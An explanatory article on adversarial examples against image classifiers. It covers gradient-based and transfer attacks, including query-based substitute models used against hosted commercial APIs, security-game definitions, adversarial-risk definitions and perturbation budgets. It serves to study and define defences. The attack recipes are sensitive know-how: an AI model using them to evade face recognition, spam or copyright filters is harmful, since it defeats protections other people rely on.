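# Adversarial examples as a security challenge: defining and testing attacks on black-box classifiers

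## What an adversarial example is, and what a security challenge adds

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks. A training algorithm adjusts a network's numerical parameters until its outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the classifier mislabel it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual example of a network that labels a picture of a panda correctly but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye.

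The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network give a label of their choosing, and they found a hard-to-see change for every network and image they tried. How the change was chosen mattered much more than its size. Computed changes left no handwritten digits correctly classified, while random noise about sixteen times as large left about half correctly classified, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

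Some researchers use the term more broadly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, include any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the attacker made it by changing another input. The kind of security challenge described below needs the narrower sense, because the attacker starts with a given input and must change it.

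### White-box access, black-box access and transfer

In a white-box attack the attacker has the whole model, parameters included, and finding an adversarial example becomes an optimisation problem. Training already relies on a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the true label, and on the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction of steepest increase. Training moves the parameters so as to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and moves the input so as to raise it. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss L:

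x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

An iterated version takes many smaller steps and trims the total change back to the permitted size after each one.

A black-box classifier shows its users only the final output, though the term's meaning varies. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses "black-box" only for attackers with little or no knowledge of the system, and "gray-box" for those who, for example, know the architecture or have data similar to the training data. The attacker in the challenge below has the full training set and the learning algorithm, and so would be gray-box under NIST's definitions.

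Hiding a model's parameters also hides its gradient, but an attacker can get round this with a transfer attack. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, uses its gradient to compute an adversarial example, and submits that example to the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to models hosted by three companies, using only the labels the models returned. They asked the target to label a small set of inputs and trained a substitute on the answers. They then used the substitute's gradients to generate new inputs in the directions where its output was changing, asked the target to label those too, and repeated the process. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the resulting adversarial examples, Google's 88.94% and Amazon's 96.19%. Other transfer attacks don't need these queries. *Defense That Attacks* (2025)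 studies an attacker who has full access to a substitute and sends nothing to the target while preparing the attack.

Adversarial examples don't always transfer, though, and how often they do depends heavily on the attack method. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under common settings, in which each pixel value could change by up to 16/255 of its range. The iterated gradient method, computed on a convolutional network called ResNet-50, succeeded against ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time but against a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, only 7.5% of the time. A stronger method called OPS, which uses many random transformations and perturbations, succeeded against the same transformer 90.6% of the time, also using examples computed on ResNet-50.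 Testing with the first method alone would have made the transformer seem nearly immune.

### How cryptography defines security

A success rate describes only the attacks tried so far, but a claim of security has to cover new ones too. The standard way to state such a claim in cryptography is to define a game.

*Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), a tutorial on the cryptography of electronic voting, sets out the parts of a security game. A challenger runs the system honestly and an attacker tries to break it. The challenger first sets up the system, usually by drawing a secret key at random. The attacker may then ask questions through an oracle, an interface that answers one kind of question and reveals nothing else. Finally, the attacker attempts some task and wins if the attempt meets a condition written in advance. The game is a probability experiment that nobody has to carry out, and what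 matters is how often a given attacker would win over all the random draws.

In a security challenge for encryption, the attacker chooses two messages. The challenger draws a key, flips a coin to pick one of the messages, encrypts it and gives the attacker the result. The attacker must say which message was encrypted. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the scheme counts as secure if no attacker within the stated limits wins with probability greater than one half plus a negligible amount. The usual limit is on running time, which may grow only as a polynomial in the size of the input. Without a limit of this kind, the attacker could try every key.

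A function of a security parameter κ, such as the key length, is "negligible" if, for every positive polynomial p, it eventually drops below 1/p(κ) and stays there. For example, 2^(−κ) is negligible, but 1/κ³ is not. At κ = 10, both are about one in a thousand. At κ = 100, 1/κ³ is one in a million, while 2^(−κ) is less than one in 10³⁰. An attacker can turn a polynomially small chance of success into a large one by trying a polynomial number of times, but a negligible chance remains negligible after that many tries.

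In some security games, guessing doesn't help the attacker, who must produce a specific object or bring about a forbidden state, such as a fraudulent election tally that passes verification. Security then requires that the attacker's total chance of winning be negligible, not just the amount by which it exceeds one half. Adversarial examples fit this pattern, with a wrong label as the forbidden state. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) adopts the game almost unchanged. The challenger trains a classifier and draws a fresh input, and the attacker queries the classifier and returns an altered version of that input. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) still uses this approach, treating attacker and defender as parties to a protocol, each with bounded computing resources,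 in which the defender may flag inputs as suspect.

### The challenge of Shi, Hsu and Bishop

*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) describes a setup that can serve as a basis for the rest of this subject. A server hosts a fixed classifier F. A user submits an input and gets back either one of N labels or the abstain output ω, a refusal to give a label. Honest users send ordinary inputs and should receive the true label. Adversarial users send altered inputs, and the server succeeds against them if it returns the true label or ω.

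The attacker knows everything about F, including its training data and learning algorithm, which are public, except the random bits used to build it. Those bits serve as a cryptographic key. In the classifier that Shi and colleagues propose, an ensemble of many two-way classifiers, the bits decide how the labels are grouped when each member is trained. Users also cannot see the intermediate values that F computes.

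1. The server builds F, drawing the hidden random bits.
2. The attacker receives the challenge point, a fixed input x with its correct label y, for which F(x) = y.
3. The attacker may submit query points q and read the outputs F(q), up to whatever limit the challenge sets.
4. The attacker returns a change ρ from the perturbation set P, the set of changes the challenge allows.
5. The attack succeeds if F(x + ρ) ∉ {F(x), ω}, that is, if the new output is neither the old label nor an abstention.

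A common choice of P lets each coordinate of the input change by less than some number c, so each pixel of an image may shift slightly. The budget is then c. In Shi and colleagues' example, x is a photograph of an attacker who wants to masquerade as someone else. The attacker has only one face and cannot search for another that the system happens to mistake for that person's.

Query points differ from the challenge point. The attacker picks them freely to learn about F, and no answer to a query counts as right or wrong. An attacker who sends the server a thousand strange images and gets back strange labels has gathered information but has not yet won.

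Step 5 describes a single run, but security is defined in terms of probability. The attacker solves the challenge by finding a change ρ that succeeds with non-negligible probability. F is secure for x if, with high probability over the way F was built, the attacker cannot find a successful change. This is computational security, which means that a successful change may well exist, but an attacker with limited running time and queries will not find it.

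The term "non-negligible" only has meaning relative to a quantity that grows, such as a key length, and a trained classifier has no key length. Shi and colleagues use the number of classes N as that quantity in their security assumption, but "negligible" has no definite meaning for a classifier with ten labels, like those in their experiments. Their formal definition for the ensemble avoids this problem by setting a threshold ε that the attacker's chance of success must exceed. A challenge for a real classifier should also set a threshold and give its numerical value.

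### A worked case on the number line

Suppose the inputs are numbers. The true class is A below 0 and B from 0 up. The classifier returns A below 0.1, abstains from 0.1 to 0.3, and returns B above 0.3. The challenge point is 0.5, which the classifier correctly labels B. The attacker may raise or lower it by at most the budget.

| Budget | Inputs within reach | Outputs within reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
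| 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | B | no win |
| 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 | B, ω | no win, only abstention |
| 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.95 | A, ω, B | win at 0.05, a real error |
| 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.2 | A, ω, B | win at 0.05, and also at −0.2, where A is correct |

The classifier withstands every budget up to 0.4 and none above it. With a budget of 0.45, the attacker can reach 0.05, which belongs to B but gets the label A. The challenge is meant to catch this kind of failure. In the last row, the shift carries the input to −0.2, which is in the other class, so the classifier is right to return A. The attacker still wins, because the winning condition compares the new output with F(0.5), not with the input's true class. Every budget above 0.5 allows such wins. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, since their security assumption presupposes that P contains no change that turns x into a legitimate member of another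 class.

The same comparison can also miss an error. Suppose the challenge point were −0.2, which the classifier correctly labels A. A shift of 0.25 moves it to 0.05, where the classifier still returns A, which is now wrong. Because the output hasn't changed, the comparison doesn't count the attack as a success.

Suppose an honest user submits 0.05. The classifier returns A, as it did for the attacker with the 0.45 budget, but this is a natural error because nobody has tampered with the input. The input and the wrong label are the same in both cases, and the only difference is that the attacker had to reach 0.05 from 0.5. Because the classifier already mislabels 0.05, that point cannot serve as a challenge point. If it could, F(x) would be A, and shifting it by 0.3, to 0.35, where the classifier correctly returns B, would count as a successful attack. The point 0.2 cannot serve either, because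 the classifier gives it no label.

An attacker who did not know the cut-offs could find them by querying the classifier. Queries at 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, all sent in one batch, would return ω, ω, ω and A. Getting A from a query does not count as a win, but the attacker learns from it that returning a shift of −0.45 will win. Because this classifier has no hidden randomness, the shift works every time. If the server had drawn the cut-offs at random and allowed no queries, the attacker would have had to choose a shift without knowing them, and the chance of success would have depended on the draw.

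### What a complete challenge has to fix

Gilmer and colleagues complained that papers on defences had not yet described precisely what attackers can and cannot do, and listed the rules that such a game needs. Their list and the challenge above together leave the following to be settled before anyone can judge a claim of security:

- which input is the challenge point, who picks it, and how everyone knows its correct label;
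- which changes P allows, how the challenge measures their size, and what the budget is;
- whether any other label wins or only one particular label, and whether the altered input must still belong to its original class;
- whether the classifier may abstain, and whether an abstention counts for the attacker, for the defender or for neither;
- what is public about the classifier, its training data and its construction, and what stays hidden;
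- how many queries the attacker may make, whether each answer is a bare label or includes scores, and whether later queries may depend on earlier answers;
- how much computation the attacker has, or that there is no limit;
- what probability of success counts as a break, and over which random draws;
- who moves first, and whether the defender may change the classifier once the attack has begun.

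## Choosing the challenge point: attacks kept apart from ordinary mistakes

If a challenge let the attacker win with any input the classifier gets wrong, a classifier with 95% accuracy on ordinary photographs would lose to someone submitting unaltered ones until it got one wrong, which would take twenty on average. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Every defence they surveyed was open to it, because every one had some error on its test set, the labelled examples that researchers hold back from training to measure accuracy. Many of the defences had raised that error to gain resistance to small changes, which made them more vulnerable to this attack than an undefended model.

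Their example is Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. Twitter users with no apparent expertise in machine learning posted pictures that fooled it, including a granola bar and a traffic cone. If pictures like these count as breaks, the challenge measures ordinary accuracy, which a test set already measures with less effort.

Shi and colleagues' challenge rules this out because the attacker must start from a fixed input that the classifier gets right. It still doesn't define what counts as "wrong" after the attacker changes the input.

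### Four definitions of a successful change

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of adversarial risk, the error rate of a classifier under attack. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the competing definitions by what each compares the new answer with. Write h(x) for the classifier's answer on the original input, c(x) for the true label, and x′ for the altered input, which must lie within the budget. An attack then succeeds under

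- **prediction change** if h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the new answer differs from the old answer;
- **corrupted instance** if h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the new answer differs from the old true label;
- **error region** if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the new answer differs from the new true label.

Szegedy and colleagues used the prediction-change definition. The corrupted-instance definition suits tasks where the classifier receives a damaged copy of an input and should recover the original's label. Only the error-region definition guarantees that the classifier mislabels the input it is given, so Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default.

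Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, set stricter conditions. The classifier must be right at x, the true label must be the same at x and x′, and the classifier must be wrong at x′. If it was already wrong at x, they count the mistake as a standard classification error, not an attack. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the same conditions. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) instead counts a change of zero as adversarial where the classifier is already wrong at x, so the test set attack is a valid attack under its definition.

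All of these are distinct for the classifier on the number line, which abstains from 0.1 to 0.3 although the true boundary between A and B is at 0.

| Original and altered input | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Suggala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.05 | attack | attack | attack | attack |
| 0.5 to −0.2 | attack | attack | no | no |
| −0.2 to 0.05 | no | no | attack | no |
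| 0.05, unchanged | no | attack | attack | no |
| 0.05 to 0.35 | attack | no | no | no |

All four definitions agree on the first row because it meets two conditions. One is that the classifier labels the original input correctly, h(x) = c(x), which fails in the last two rows. This condition makes prediction change and corrupted instance the same test. The other is that the change preserves the true label, c(x′) = c(x), which fails in the second and third rows. This condition makes corrupted instance and error region the same test. When both conditions hold for every input and every permitted change, the four definitions are equivalent.

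*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still uses this three-way division. Shi and colleagues' challenge requires the initial classification to be correct, so it only needs to test whether the prediction changes (plus the exception for abstaining). In practice, this means nobody needs to know the true label of x′. Whether the true label stays the same depends on the perturbation set.

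Suggala and colleagues were responding to earlier papers that argued no classifier could be both highly accurate and robust, even though people seem to manage both. If two nearby inputs belong to different classes, an accurate classifier has to change its answer between them, and the prediction-change definition counts this as a weakness. Suggala and colleagues proved that the conflict disappears under the stricter definition, which requires the true label to stay the same, when the true labels are those of a Bayes optimal classifier, meaning one with the lowest achievable error. Any classifier that minimises ordinary error plus a fixed multiple of adversarial error is then also Bayes optimal. Without the requirement that the true label stay the same, their proof needed the extra assumption that the true class almost never changes when an input is altered within the budget.

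### A conjunction with nine variables too many

An example that Diochnos and colleagues worked out in general form shows most clearly how much the definitions can differ. Inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely, and the attacker can flip bits. Robustness here means the average number of flips that a successful attack needs. A monotone conjunction is a rule that returns 1 if every variable on its list equals 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the correct label is 1 exactly when x₁ is 1, but the learned hypothesis requires x₁ to x₁₀ all to be 1.

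For prediction change, their theorem gives |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|), where |h| is the number of variables in the hypothesis. With ten variables that is 5 + 1/1024, or about 5 flips. On average five of the ten bits are 0, and the attacker must flip all of them to change the answer from 0 to 1. The small extra term comes from the input with ten 1s, where a single flip is enough.

For the error-region definition, the theorem gives an upper bound of 1 + min(|h|, |c|), which is 2 here. The hypothesis is wrong whenever x₁ is 1 and any of the other nine variables is 0, so an attacker who receives an input with x₁ = 0 can usually succeed by flipping x₁ alone. The exception is the input with x₁ = 0 and the other nine variables all equal to 1, where the attacker has to flip x₁ and one other variable.

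Only ten bits matter, so one can also compute the exact averages from all 1,024 patterns. The hypothesis is wrong on 511 of them before any attack, and those need no flips under the corrupted-instance or error-region definition.

| Definition | Average flips, all inputs | Average flips, correctly classified inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 5.00 | 5.49 |
| Corrupted instance | 2.75 | 5.49 |
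| Error region | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Starting only from correctly classified inputs necessarily makes the first two rows agree, but it does not narrow their gap with error region, because flipping one bit can change the correct label. Take an input with x₁ = 0, which the hypothesis correctly labels 0. An attacker who turns all ten bits to 1 changes the prediction to 1 and succeeds under prediction change, although 1 is now the correct label. An attacker who flips only x₁ causes a real mistake in most cases, but this does not count under prediction change because the prediction is still 0. The conditions of Suggala and colleagues exclude both attacks. Of the 513 correctly classified patterns, they leave only the pattern of ten 1s open to attack.

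The gap also appears with hypotheses that are almost never wrong, not only with one that is wrong half the time. Diochnos and colleagues trained hypotheses on 7,232 random strings of 100 bits. Their learning algorithm starts with a conjunction of all 100 variables and removes any that a positive example contradicts. When the true conjunction had 20 or more variables, the training set almost never contained a positive example, so the algorithm kept all 100. The resulting hypothesis had an average error below one in ten thousand, because it and the true conjunction both return 0 on nearly every input. Its robustness was about 50 flips under the prediction change and corrupted instance definitions. Under error region, it was about half the number of variables in the true conjunction, or around 10 flips when there were 20 variables. With a second algorithm, which never produced a hypothesis longer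 than the true conjunction, the three figures were close together.

So the choice of definition matters even when the classifier is highly accurate. Someone who defines an adversarial example by a change in prediction, because that is easy to check, still has to show that the permitted changes to the input keep the true label.

### Who picks the point

In nearly all the defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed, and in the game of Garg and colleagues, the starting point is a random draw from the same source as the ordinary data. Shi and colleagues instead treat the starting point x as a parameter of the attack, fixed in advance. A third option is to let the attacker choose it, as some real attackers can. Gilmer and colleagues describe a group of people whom a face recognition system bars from a building and who need to get only one member inside. They also describe a troll who wants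 to get any objectionable picture at all onto a social network.

Being able to choose helps an attacker a lot. Suppose an attack works on 5% of faces, independently from one person to the next. One person gets in with probability 0.05. In a group of twenty, the chance that the attack works for at least one person is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

"Fixed in advance" should also mean fixed before the server draws the hidden random bits. An attacker who picks x after studying the finished classifier may choose a point where it is weak. A defender who picks x at that stage may choose a point where the classifier is strong, so surviving the challenge proves little.

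In the first version of their paper, Shi and colleagues called F secure if the attacker cannot find a successful change for any x. In the second, they define security for one challenge point x at a time. The narrower claim fits their formal definitions better, since those take a single challenge point as given.

On the number line, the classifier withstands every budget up to 0.4 at the point 0.5. At 0.31, which it also labels correctly, a shift of −0.25 reaches 0.06 and produces a wrong A. Across all correctly classified points, it withstands only budgets up to 0.2, the width of the zone where it abstains. If it had no such zone and switched directly from A to B at 0.1, a claim about all x would fail even for tiny budgets, because a shift of a thousandth would produce a wrong A at the correctly classified point 0.1001. A claim about all x therefore needs either a stated set of inputs for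 x or a reason why an attacker could not find the changes that cause errors.

### A guarantee for one point and an average over many

In the challenge, security for x involves a probability over the random ways of building F, while x stays fixed. The usual robustness score instead averages over inputs for a fixed F. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this makes the score an expectation rather than a worst-case guarantee.

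If an attack succeeds 10% of the time overall, every face might defeat one build of the classifier in ten, or one face in ten might defeat every build while the others defeat none. A score averaged over faces and builds is the same in both cases. In the second case, though, a person with one of the successful faces gets in every time, so a guarantee for that particular x would be false. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) similarly criticizes a statement such as "90% robust accuracy" at a budget of 4/255 because it "says nothing about the samples that are the easiest to attack". The paper's proposed audit looks for those samples and rates a failure as more severe the smaller the change that causes it.

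A guarantee for one point x, by contrast, may matter a great deal to the person whose face is x, but it implies nothing about anyone else's face. A tester with enough resources should report the success rate for each point on a list drawn up before the test, and give the worst point's rate alongside the average.

Most published results are averages, and converting them into the terms of the challenge takes a little arithmetic. Take 1,000 inputs and a classifier with 90% accuracy, so that 900 can serve as challenge points. If attacks succeed on 30% of those, 270 fall and 630 survive. The robust accuracy, meaning the share of all inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack, is 63%. In general,

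robust accuracy = accuracy × (1 − attack success rate on correctly classified points)

This assumes that inputs misclassified before the attack stay misclassified, and that the classifier never abstains. The same classifier then has an attack success rate of 30% and an error under attack of 37%, of which 10 points are natural error and 27 are due to the attack. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) calls the 37% "robust error". Its "consistent robust error" considers only changes that keep the true label, and its "consistent boundary error" also leaves out inputs that were already misclassified. If every permitted change keeps the true label, the consistent boundary error here is 27%.

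Two classifiers with the same robust accuracy can differ greatly in security. A classifier with 70% accuracy and 63% robust accuracy loses only 10% of its challenge points to attack. It has the same robust accuracy as the 90% classifier and does much better in the challenge, but it makes far more mistakes for honest users. Anyone who reports robust accuracy or the challenge result should also report ordinary accuracy.

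### Whether real attackers start from a given point

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that many real attacks begin from a fixed starting point. Spammers compose image spam from scratch to get past filters. Malware authors can write any program that does the intended damage, and it would be strange for them to start with a random malicious one and make only small edits. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera.

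Their discussion of faces applies directly to Shi and colleagues' example of an attacker who wants to pass for someone else. If a guard stands by the camera, the attacker would do better with a disguise that also fools the guard. If nobody is watching, the attacker has no reason to stay close to a picture of their own face.

Some of Gilmer and colleagues' cases do have a given starting point. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get that match past the copyright filter, and someone who posts a compromising picture to harass a person needs that person to be recognisable. Both start from fixed content but can crop it, re-film it or add a border, so the small budget does not fit these cases. Gilmer and colleagues also cite an older distinction from spam research between a spammer who wants to get any message through and one who has a particular message to deliver,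 and the fixed challenge point models the second.

The objection also applies only to a classifier that passes the challenge. An attacker who can submit anything can also submit small changes to a given input, so a classifier that fails is insecure against that attacker too. To conclude from a pass that a deployed system is secure, a designer has to argue separately that its attackers can't choose their starting points.

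Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the same paper, responded to the test set attack in a subsection giving a different view. He argued that the volume of errors matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered input for each original. These inputs have zero volume in the space of possible images, yet most undefended models misclassify them with very high probability, and an attacker can produce one whenever needed. A natural error on a traffic cone doesn't help an attacker who needs a particular photograph misclassified.

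Goodfellow would settle the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy by estimating how often attackers are present. In his example, a defended model beats an undefended one only if attackers of the specified kind are present at least 7.1% of the time. This seems the better way to frame the choice, although that frequency is hard to estimate.

### Adversarial examples and errors under noise

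Another objection is that attacks and ordinary mistakes may not be separate phenomena. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compares the errors that an attacker finds close to an image with those that appear when Gaussian noise is added to it. This noise shifts each pixel value independently by a random amount with standard deviation σ.

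For a linear classifier, the two are tied together exactly. Its errors fill everything on the far side of a flat boundary. If noise around the image x₀ causes an error with probability μ, the distance from x₀ to the nearest error is

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. The number of pixels does not enter the formula, but it does determine how far the noise itself travels, which is about σ√n for n pixel values. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, have 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies at distance 5.54. A 1% error rate among copies at that distance implies an error more than twenty times closer.

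Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues measured how closely they match this prediction. For most test images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the nearest error they could find was at roughly the distance the formula predicts. In one CIFAR-10 case, noise made the network answer "frog" 0.21% of the time. The formula predicted an error at distance 0.081, and a search found one at 0.159. In an ImageNet case, the formula predicted 0.246 and the search found an error at 0.189. They concluded that nearby errors are unsurprising given how these networks handle noise, and that a model that still makes mistakes on noisy images is not secure.

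They also proved that, for any model with error rate μ under noise, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Diochnos and colleagues have a similar theorem for uniformly random bit strings. For any classifier with 1% natural error on 10,000-bit strings, flipping about 117 bits on average is enough to cause a mistake. They caution that such results do not cover images or speech.

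There is still reason to fix x. The theorem of Ford and colleagues concerns typical noisy copies, while the challenge point is a clean image that may lie further from any error. For clean images they rely on a measured pattern, which has an exception. A network trained to resist small changes on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, became more robust to them without getting better under noise. The results also concern whether a nearby error exists, while Shi and colleagues aim only to make such errors hard to find, citing this line of work as evidence that they are probably unavoidable.

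Random noise gives the attacker an easy method that any challenge should allow for. Suppose the challenge permits changes large enough to include noise that causes an error 1% of the time. An attacker with no queries can return one random noisy copy and has a 1% chance of winning. An attacker with 500 queries can submit 500 noisy copies in one batch and return one that produced a wrong label. If the noise draws are independent, the chance that at least one works is above 99%. A defender can measure this error rate before anyone attempts a more sophisticated attack. Ford and colleagues ran this check on several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and found that none improved accuracy under noise.

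### A contest without a fixed point

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) designed a contest in which attackers don't have to start from a given image. Defenders submit a model that labels an image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers get the complete model and may submit any image. A single image breaks the defence if a panel of people all agree that it unambiguously shows one of the two and the model confidently gives the other label. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

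The human judges serve the same purpose as the fixed point in the challenge of Shi and colleagues. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explained that the judges allow attackers to submit arbitrary images instead of slightly modified test images. The contest therefore uses the error-region definition, with people supplying c(x′), and natural errors also count as breaks. The organisers could accept this because they chose a task on which existing methods could already reach perfect accuracy on ordinary test images, and because a model could abstain on up to 20% of the clean images that it had to pass to qualify. A task with a persistent 5% error rate would have made the test set attack possible again. Judging also takes time, so the rules limited each team to ten images a day.

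Before the full contest came a warm-up, in which defences had to withstand three fixed attacks. The project's code page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists each model's accuracy on the 80% of images where it was most confident. An undefended network got 92.2% of the rotated and shifted images right, but only 1.6% and 4.0% under the two attacks that altered pixels. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on everything. The organisers wrote in April 2020 that they were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest, according to the copy of the page kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The code was last changed in September 2020, and the page still describes the contest as upcoming.

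## Setting the perturbation budget

The perturbation set P usually consists of all changes up to a certain size, which is the budget. Papers on images mostly measure size by one of three distances:

- **ℓ∞**, the largest change to any single value;
- **ℓ2**, the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- **ℓ0**, the number of values that change at all, by however much.

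A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255 for the red, green or blue of one pixel. The usual budget is an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attack may change every value at once, each by up to 8. A pixel with the values (200, 120, 3) can become anything from (192, 112, 0) to (208, 128, 11), since the blue value can't go below 0. With 17 choices for each value that isn't near an end of the scale, one photograph has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions, far too many to check one by one.

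The three distances can disagree completely about which changes are small.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 photograph | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 3,072 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |

The two changes have almost the same Euclidean length, but an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits only the upper one, and an ℓ0 budget of 3 permits only the lower one.

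### Keeping the true class fixed

An attacker wins the challenge by producing any new label, so P must not contain a change that turns x into a real member of another class. Shi and colleagues implicitly assume this when they assume that a simpler classifier is hard to attack. They prove that anyone who can attack their ensemble can also attack the simpler classifier with the same P. The proof holds even if P contains such a change, since an attacker could use it to win both challenges, but the assumption that the simpler classifier is hard to attack would then be false.

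The condition has a precise form in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). Write O(x) for the label that people would give x, with ⊥ for an image they could not label. The size of the smallest change that leads to another class is

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

and the budget has to stay below it. For the point 0.5 on the number line, ε* is 0.5. For photographs nobody can calculate ε*, because it depends on what people see. It also varies from one image to the next, so a challenge with many points needs a budget below the smallest ε* among them.

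Even a budget below ε* leaves some errors untested. Suppose the nearest image of another class lies at distance ε*, while some image further away still plainly shows the original object. A budget below ε* excludes the more distant image, so the classifier can fail on it without losing the challenge. A budget large enough to include it also admits the image of the other class. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in one ImageNet picture with a pineapple, a change of Euclidean length 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible.

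A better distance would solve this if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could correctly label any new image by finding the nearest of a few examples, one from each class.

### When the budget is too large

MNIST digits show most clearly how a large perturbation budget can erase an image's content. Their pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and researchers have commonly used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 or 0.4. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey, because every pixel value is within 0.5 of the midpoint.

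Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within these budgets that would change which digit people see. For each test digit, their program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the test digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit gave it the same new label.

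| Digits | Share with a new label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| Altered by program, budget 0.3 | 21% |
| Altered by hand, budget 0.3 | 26% |
| Altered by program, budget 0.4 | 37% |
| Altered by hand, budget 0.4 | 88% |

They gave these digits to a model whose designers had proved that it would label 87% of the test set correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by program at 0.4, the model returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On those altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it covers changes that should alter the answer. If an altered 3 now looks like a 5 to everyone, a model still passes the challenge by answering 3 and fails by answering 5.

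Testing with a perturbation budget large enough to change which digit people see can rank classifiers in the wrong order. A program altered digits with a budget of 0.3, and people gave some of them new labels. An undefended network agreed with the new labels on 33% of those digits, while a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 agreed on none.

Photographs have the same problem at smaller budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and another in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues used the 16/255 budget to compare transfer attacks.

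### When the budget leaves attacks out

*Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) gives small shifts and rotations as examples of why no single distance captures every change a person would overlook. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change a value from 0 to 255 wherever black meets white. Hardly anyone would notice, but the change exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

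Classifiers often do badly on perturbations just outside the set they were trained to resist. According to Tramèr and colleagues, a network trained against perturbations of 0.3 on MNIST has very little resistance at 0.4. Shi and colleagues note that other researchers broke defences of this type by changing which perturbations were allowed. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten published models under several distances and found that counting only the worst result for each model lowered measured robustness by 23.5 percentage points on average.

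Döttling and colleagues constructed a task for which no small model can be robust at every distance a tester might later choose, although a small model can be robust at any one distance that its designer knows beforehand.

In the simplified version of their task, an input consists of three encrypted copies of its class, 0 or 1, each under a different key. Each of three possible distances protects a different two copies by making any change to them exceed the budget, so the attacker can replace only the remaining one. The keys are so long that the model can store only one. If the designer knows the distance, they can store the key to a protected copy, and the classifier always decrypts the right class. Otherwise, they have to choose a key without knowing which copies will be protected. The attacker can then pick a distance that leaves the chosen copy unprotected and replace it with an encryption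 of the opposite class. The classifier gives the wrong answer because it can't decrypt the other two copies. With all three keys, it could take a majority vote and be right under any of the three distances.

The attacker can find out which key the model holds by altering copies and querying the model, because altering a copy affects the answers only if the model can read that copy.

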